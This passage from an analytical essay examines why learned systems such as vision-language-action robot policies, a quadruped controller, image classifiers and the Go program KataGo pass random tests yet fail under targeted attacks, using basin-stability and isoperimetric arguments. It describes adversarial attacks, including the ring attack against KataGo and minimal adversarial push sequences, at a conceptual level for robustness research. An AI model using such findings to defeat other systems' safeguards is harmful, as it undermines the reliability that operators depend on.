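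The $\pi_{0.5}$ network uses the object's name in the instruction to find the object in the camera image, and the instruction's words also influence the arm's movement directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each connection in turn. By a stricter count than before, the unaltered network reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the connection through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct connection raised it to 64.

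When every object was in its usual place, the network without the direct connection still reached the right object in 199 of 200 trials. Both connections lead to the same spot in that arrangement, so the standard test can't show that they conflict.

Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the image connection and suppressed the direct one while the arm was running, without retraining the network. Success with swapped objects rose from 17% to 41% in the group of tasks where $\pi_{0.5}$ had done worst, and success on the standard test fell only from 97% to 95%. The network therefore already had much of the skill needed to handle a moved object.

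Memorised destinations explain only part of the drop. In another set of tasks, with objects moved by less than 20 cm, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached the right object every time but completed only 47.5% of the tasks. Memorised destinations also can't explain the failures from a new starting pose, because the objects haven't moved and the memorised destination is still correct. In those failures, the arm seems unable to steer from a position that the demonstrations rarely or never included.

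### Higher scores in 2026

Newer policies do much better on LIBERO-Plus. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a score of 84.6% for $\pi_{0.5}$, and *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 84.5% for it and 86.2% for an improved version. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a policy that scores 87.8% overall. With changed starting poses, that policy scores 96.2%, while $\pi_0$ scored about 6%. Policies that learn from demonstrations can evidently overcome this weakness. All these figures are averages over fixed changes, so a search for the worst pose might still find failures.

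A high score on one benchmark also doesn't guarantee a high score on the other. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 86% of LIBERO-Plus trials with moved or added objects but only 32% of LIBERO-PRO trials with swapped objects.

LIBERO-PRO's scores for changed tasks should be interpreted with particular care, because the usual software takes the instruction from a file name that stays the same when the task changes. A policy may therefore receive the old instruction and be scored as failing because it didn't do the new task. Singh and Kanjilal cite a retest in which $\pi_{0.5}$'s score rose from 4% to 26% once it received the right instruction.

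Reinforcement learning has helped in at least one new system, *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), in which a language model plans the steps and a frozen robot policy carries them out. Training the planner on examples raised the system's LIBERO-Plus score from 19.2% to 66.7%, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 72.2%.

*HarnessPAI* (2026) reports that more varied demonstrations also raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s success on LIBERO-PRO's swapped objects and changed tasks from 34.9% to 73.7%. The extra demonstrations came from the same altered tasks as the test, with different random starts, so the gain shows the effect of practising on known changes.

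Singh and Kanjilal instead rearranged LIBERO's demonstrations at random, without using LIBERO-PRO's layouts. They also gave their policy, RageVLA, an explicit list of the objects and their positions. With swapped objects, RageVLA succeeded in 96.5% of trials, compared with 19.5% for $\pi_{0.5}$ on the same tasks. It succeeded in 86.5% of trials when an object was moved 28 cm in one direction, and in 49.5% when it was moved the same distance in the other.

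To check that RageVLA uses the positions, Singh and Kanjilal shuffled them in the list while leaving the camera images correct. Success in the original scenes fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the policy wasn't replaying a motion that suited those scenes. However, their training data did not vary the objects' colours or textures, and on long tasks with objects of altered appearance, RageVLA succeeded in 45% of trials, compared with 92% for $\pi_{0.5}$.

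## How a basin can be wide on average and still have its edge close by

The humanoid controller that trained under random disturbances survived nearly all of them, but none of the attacks that an adversary chose within the same limits. Both results can be true of the same basin because random tests estimate how much of the surrounding space it fills, while an adversary looks for the nearest part of its edge.

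### Volume and distance

Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, proposed measuring stability by volume. Let $B$ be the basin of the desired state and $Q$ the region that disturbances might push the system into. The basin stability is

$$S = \frac{\mathrm{Vol}(B \cap Q)}{\mathrm{Vol}(Q)}.$$

To estimate $S$, one draws $T$ random starting points from $Q$ and calculates the share that return to the desired state. The standard error is $\sqrt{S(1-S)/T}$, which is below 0.023 for 500 points. This error doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so the method works for very large systems.

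Menck and colleagues illustrate this with a model of the Amazon, where forest makes its own rain. Forest cover $C$ changes at the rate $r(1-C)C - xC$ if it is above a threshold, and dies off below it. With $r = 1$ and $x = 0.2$, cover that starts above the threshold settles at 80%. If a drier climate raises the threshold from 30% to 70%, the basin shrinks from 70% of the possible range to 30%, but the forest still recovers from small losses at the same speed, so measuring that speed would give no warning.

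In the forest model, the edge gets closer to the goal as the basin shrinks. In more dimensions, a basin can have a large volume and still have an edge close to the goal. For example, an agent might move in a square ten metres wide with the goal at its centre, and get back to the goal from everywhere except a disc of radius 0.5 m. Its basin fills more than 99% of the square, but the disc's rim, which is part of the basin's edge, comes within 10 cm of the goal.

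Menck and colleagues preferred volume because nobody can tell in advance which direction matters most in a system with many variables. Halekotte and Feudel (2020), in *Minimal fatal shocks in multistable complex networks*, search for that direction. If $X_0$ is the desired state, the minimal fatal shock is the smallest sudden change that puts the system outside its basin, and its size is

$$d^* = \min\{\lVert x \rVert : X_0 + x \notin B\}.$$

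The search first tries random shocks, and each time it finds a fatal one, it tries only smaller ones from then on. It then holds the size fixed, turns the shock toward the direction that grows most over a short simulation, reduces the size a little and repeats. Different runs can end at different shocks, so Halekotte and Feudel keep the smallest, though they acknowledge that a smaller one may exist. ANYmal's adversary used lurches and strained motors to guide its search in much the same way.

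Halekotte and Feudel looked for the smallest shock that would cause a power cut in a simplified model of the British power grid with 120 nodes. That shock slowed seven northern nodes, which a single line connects to the rest of the grid, and sped up nodes elsewhere until the line overloaded. A random shock would rarely have this pattern, and they warn that basin size alone can understate the risk from particular disturbances.

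The drawback of using distance instead of a success rate is that someone has to choose how to measure it. The grid model has two kinds of variable with different units, and Halekotte and Feudel avoided the problem by shocking only one kind. Similarly, there is no natural way to add a 3° tilt error to a 15-newton force on a robot's foot.

### Thin basins, holes and tentacles

A basin with a nearby edge might be thin throughout, so that nearly every point in it is close to the edge, or it might be wide but contain holes. The failures Lan and colleagues found by altering Go positions look more like holes, because very few of the altered positions made KataGo's network fail, yet nearly every game had one that did.

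In the extreme case, called a riddled basin, every point has holes arbitrarily close to it. The basin can still fill most of the space, even though the distance to its edge is zero everywhere. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) reports that estimates of basin stability remain meaningful when the edge is fractal but reach their limits with riddled basins.

The best-studied high-dimensional basins belong to a ring of oscillators, which behave like clock hands that each turn toward their two neighbours. The hands may end up all parallel or in a pattern that twists through $q$ full turns around the ring. In *Basins with Tentacles*, Zhang and Strogatz (2021) simulated a ring of 83 hands, which has 41 stable patterns. They moved away from a pattern in 1,000 random directions and recorded where each path first left its basin. They also started the ring from up to ten million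 random arrangements and recorded how far each was from the pattern it settled into.

The two sets of distances hardly overlapped. Almost every random start was farther from its final pattern than the first edge of that pattern's basin. The basins must therefore continue beyond that edge, and Zhang and Strogatz compare them to octopuses, with nearly all their volume in long tentacles. Cubes around the patterns, with sizes based on the first edge, would cover at most $10^{-34}$ of the space.

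When a basin has tentacles, a system can fail after a medium push and recover from a harder one in the same direction. This matters for tests that increase the force along one direction until something fails. Halekotte and Feudel found a similar problem in the power grid, where a harmless shock of one size didn't mean that all smaller shocks were harmless.

Zhang and Strogatz expect tentacles to be common because of a counting argument. If every basin fitted inside a cube half as wide as the space, filling 83 dimensions would take at least $2^{83}$ basins, or about $10^{25}$. The ring has 41, so some must stretch across the space. This argument probably doesn't apply to a walking robot. If the robot ends up either walking or on the floor, the basin of falling could fill most of the space, and the basin of walking could still be compact.

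Groisman (2026), in *The tentacles landscape*, proved much of this picture for a ring with a slightly different coupling. (Whether all of it holds for the original ring remains open.) Starting with all $n$ hands parallel, the nearest edge is at a distance of $\pi/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.2$ however many hands there are. In a typical direction, the first edge is at about

$$\frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{\frac{n}{\ln n}},$$

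which is roughly 19 for a thousand hands and 420 for a million. The shortest way out is to turn one hand a quarter-turn forward and its neighbour a quarter-turn back. A random shock of the same size is spread over all the hands and barely moves any pair apart.

Far from the patterns, Groisman's basins are thin throughout. One basin ends and another begins where two neighbouring hands point in opposite directions. In a random arrangement of a thousand hands, about three neighbouring pairs are within 0.01 radians of doing so.

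### One random push sequence in a million

The same effect appears in a much simpler model of a robot. Suppose a tester pushes it fifty times a second for ten seconds, along two horizontal axes. That makes 1,000 numbers $x_1, \dots, x_{1000}$, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Suppose also that the robot falls whenever

$$\sum_{i=1}^{1000} w_i x_i > c, \qquad \text{where } \sum_i w_i^2 = 1.$$

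The weight $w_i$ has a sign that depends on which way a push at moment $i$ tips the robot, and a magnitude that is large if the robot is easy to tip at that moment. The boundary between surviving and falling is flat and lies a distance $c$ from zero push.

A weighted sum of independent normal variables is normal, and here its standard deviation is $s$. The robot therefore falls with probability $\Phi(-c/s)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If it falls once in a million sequences, $c = 4.75s$.

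A typical random sequence has length $\sqrt{1000}\,s \approx 31.6s$, since the average of $\sum x_i^2$ is $1000s^2$, and few sequences differ from this length by more than $2s$. The shortest fatal sequence, $x_i = c\,w_i$, is only 15% as long. If all the weights are the same size, each of its pushes is just $0.15s$, but every one tips the robot the wrong way, whereas the much stronger random pushes mostly cancel out.

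| Failure rate under random pushes | Distance to the boundary | Share of a typical random sequence's length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33$s$ | 7% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 2.75$s$ | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75$s$ | 15% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00$s$ | 19% |

After 1,000 trials without a fall, as in ANYmal's standard push tests, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A sequence of pushes with 9% of the overall magnitude of those the robot survived could still make it fall.

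Making the robot more reliable also moves the boundary surprisingly little. Cutting the failure rate from one fall in a million to one in a billion makes the shortest fatal sequence only 26% longer. For that sequence to be as long as a typical random one, the failure rate would have to be about $10^{-219}$, which is far too low to check by random testing.

The distance to the boundary, $4.75s$, doesn't depend on the number of components, but the length of a typical random sequence grows with the square root of that number. With ten components, the boundary is farther away than a typical random sequence. With a million, it is only 0.5% as far. By the same arithmetic, going from 15 numbers to 24 in Gleave's comparison of sumo bodies reduces the ratio of boundary distance to typical length by only a fifth.

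### Boundaries that aren't flat

Real failure boundaries are rarely flat, but a theorem covers every shape. Let $E$ be the set of fatal sequences and $\mu$ its probability, with $\mu < 1/2$. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that a random sequence $x$ satisfies

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{dist}(x, E) \le \varepsilon\big] \ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{\varepsilon}{s}\right).$$

With $\mu$ at one in a million and $\varepsilon = 4.75s$, the right-hand side is one half, so at least half of all random sequences are within $4.75s$ of a fatal one, whatever the shape of $E$. All but at most one in a million are within $9.5s$. These fractions are exact when $E$ has a flat boundary, and no other shape can keep the failures farther from typical sequences.

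However, the theorem measures distance from a random sequence, which already has a length of about $31.6s$. A tester usually wants to know the distance from no push at all. Suppose the robot falls only when the total length of the sequence exceeds $35s$, whatever the timing. About one in a million random sequences also does this. A typical random sequence is then only $3.4s$ from failure, as the theorem requires, but no sequence shorter than $35s$ can topple the robot, so small pushes are harmless no matter how well an adversary times them.

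There could also be a tiny hole close to zero, which would hardly change the failure rate because random sequences almost never land there. So with a failure rate of one in a million, the shortest fatal sequence could have any length from almost zero to $35s$. We can't infer much about small attacks from the rate without knowing something about the boundary's shape.

ANYmal's blind controller withstood strong constant pushes but not well-timed ones within the same limits, so the total amount of pushing can't be what decides whether it falls. This rules out the reassuring case in which only the total matters, but it doesn't show that the controller's boundary is flat.

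### What image classifiers add

The clearest measurements come from classifiers, where an "attack" is a small change to an input that makes the network give the wrong label. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (better known by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) chose a problem simple enough to analyse. Each input is a point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to identify which sphere the point is on.

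After training on 50 million points, a network made no errors on 20 million new ones. A search that moved only along the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that, for any network with error rate $\mu$ on this problem in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

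$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most 0.10. Researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance was close to this maximum. The networks would therefore have to make fewer errors for the distance to increase much.

Training on average performance can introduce errors that were not there before. Gilmer and colleagues started one network from a perfect solution, with no errors anywhere, and trained it in the usual way. Its average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps a search could find errors. These errors were not inevitable, because the same design reached a perfect solution by itself when it had unlimited training data.

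*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a related result, that in high dimensions almost every point on a sphere is a short step from any set that isn't too small. Such theorems depend on how the data are spread out. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), later work shows that errors near typical inputs are avoidable if each class is concentrated in a small enough region. Gilmer and colleagues also found that their bound doesn't carry over to images of handwritten digits. A set containing 1% of those images could be an average distance of 6.59 away, compared with 1.3 for the errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate. On real data, then, there can be plenty of room to move errors farther from typical inputs without lowering the error rate.

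These distances all start from random data points. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues also measured the distance from a clean image to the nearest error, the equivalent of starting from a robot that nobody has pushed. The isoperimetric inequality gives no guarantee for this distance, so they compared real networks with the flat-boundary formula. They found the level of random noise that made a network wrong 1% of the time, then searched for the smallest change that fooled it. For most images, the formula predicted the distance well.

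In one example, random noise with a typical length of 31.4 made a network misclassify a panda as a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. But it also found a change of only 0.024 that made the network classify the panda as an indri, a kind of lemur. Assuming a flat boundary can therefore give a good estimate of the distance to one kind of error while missing a much closer error of another kind.

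Training against attacks can also move the boundary farther out than the formula predicts, as Ford and colleagues found with one of their networks. They recommend also testing any defence under random noise, because several defences that only made attacks harder to find did not improve performance under noise. This test is easy to run on robots too. The humanoid controller trained with SA2RT passes it, since that training also improved its success under random disturbances.

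Classifiers are decent evidence about robots because a frozen controller in a deterministic simulator also divides inputs into two classes, the push sequences that topple the robot and those that don't. Nobody seems to have checked whether the boundary between them is close to flat. One could check by comparing the robot's fall rate under random pushes with the smallest push an adversary needs to topple it.

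### What could "thin" mean in Go?

Measuring how wide a basin is, or how close its edge is, requires a definition of distance, and there is no agreed one for Go strategies. Tseng and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious what robustness means for a Go program, whereas for an image classifier one can ask about all images within a given distance.

The distance between normal play and a failure depends on what is counted. The positions that Lan and colleagues found differ from ordinary ones by only one or two stones, but an opponent may have no way to reach them. The ring attack is far from normal play if we count the attacker's unusual moves, but close if we count KataGo's moves, because KataGo would have won with a single different move just before the end.

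It might be more natural to measure distance between strategies, counting two as close if small changes lead from one to the other. In the simulated runner's game, many of the strategies between normal blocking and the adversary's did worse than normal blocking. That suggests the losing matchups form a separate region rather than an edge right beside normal play. If so, the runner's basin isn't thin, and KataGo's probably isn't either.

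The compute needed to find an attack is a different quantity from the distance to the boundary. It applies to any agent, and it matters in practice, since an attack that takes more compute than anyone has is not much of a threat. But it can differ widely between two robots with the same flat boundary at $4.75s$. On the first, the tester can measure how far each push makes the robot lean, and so can work out all the weights, and hence the fatal sequence, from about 1,000 runs, one for each component. On the second, the tester sees only whether the robot falls, and random search takes about a million runs to find a single failure. The boundaries are equally close, but the second robot takes about a thousand times as many runs.

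The effort needed to find an attack also depends on where the search starts and what attackers already know. For example, the larger ring took far less effort to find for someone who already had the 2023 adversary. Using an attack can also take much less effort than finding it. Wang and colleagues stress that human experts can carry out the ring attack without a computer's help, so any number of strong amateurs can use what one difficult search finds.

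The effort needed to attack a Go program is therefore a reasonable measure of how well protected it is, but a poor measure of how close the basin's edge is. It is safer to say that KataGo's basin leaves out some opponents, including ones that play badly, because the games support that claim directly and it doesn't depend on measuring distance.

### Is an opponent a disturbance?

A more basic objection is that an adversary doesn't fit Flint's definition of a disturbance. A gust of wind isn't aimed at making a robot fall, while an adversary is trained to do that. On this view, a game between KataGo and its adversary is a contest between two optimizers, and losing it doesn't necessarily show fragility, just as a valley isn't a poor trap for a ball because a person can carry the ball out.

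Flint's essay, *The ground of optimization*, gives this objection some support, because it defines an optimizing system as physically closed, containing both whatever does the optimizing and whatever is optimized. If the adversary is inside the system, its moves are not a disturbance from outside. KataGo, the board and the adversary together tend toward a win for the adversary instead of a win for KataGo.

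The objection is strong when the opponent is better overall. We learn very little about OpenAI Five's basin from its losses to its successor, Rerun, except that better players exist. The objection is much weaker for KataGo's adversary, which loses to amateurs.

An adversary needs a long search to find its attack, but the attack itself may not need to adapt to the victim. The adversarial blocker in *You Shall Not Pass*, for instance, won almost as often when Bui and colleagues blinded it. Such an attack is a disturbance in the ordinary sense, even though an optimizer found it. Researchers could check whether this holds for other victims by recording a successful attack and replaying it from slightly different starting conditions. If the replay still works, the failure comes from the victim's basin. If the attack works only when the adversary can react, the contest view is more accurate. That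 may well be the case for the ring attack, since both the adversary and Pelrine have to respond to what KataGo does.

### Was the real target beating copies of itself?

One could also argue that KataGo never failed at its goal. It trained almost entirely against itself, so its learned target set may have been "a win against a copy of KataGo" rather than "a win". Losing to a strange opponent would then show that it learned a different goal from the one its developers wanted, but would not show how wide its basin is.

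Tseng and colleagues come close to this view when they suggest that self-play probably caused the weakness. But self-play can explain how a mistake survived training without KataGo having a different goal. KataGo beats professionals and other programs that play quite unlike it, so it tends to win against opponents in general.

KataGo wrongly rates its position highly until just before the capture, which also counts against the view that its target covers only games against copies of itself. There would be no particular reason for a program with that target to rate these positions so highly and then reverse its rating. We would expect this pattern from a program that evaluates the game by its ordinary result and misjudges the position.

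We can still describe KataGo's failure in more than one way. We can say that its target is winning and its basin excludes certain opponents, or that its target is winning against the opponents it can handle and its basin is wide. Both descriptions fit every game it has played. The second is less useful because we would have to redefine the target each time someone found a new attack, and failure would be impossible by definition.

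The idea of a narrower target also doesn't apply much beyond games. ANYmal's controllers never trained against copies of themselves, and the convolutional Go network that learned from human games misjudged rings without any self-play.
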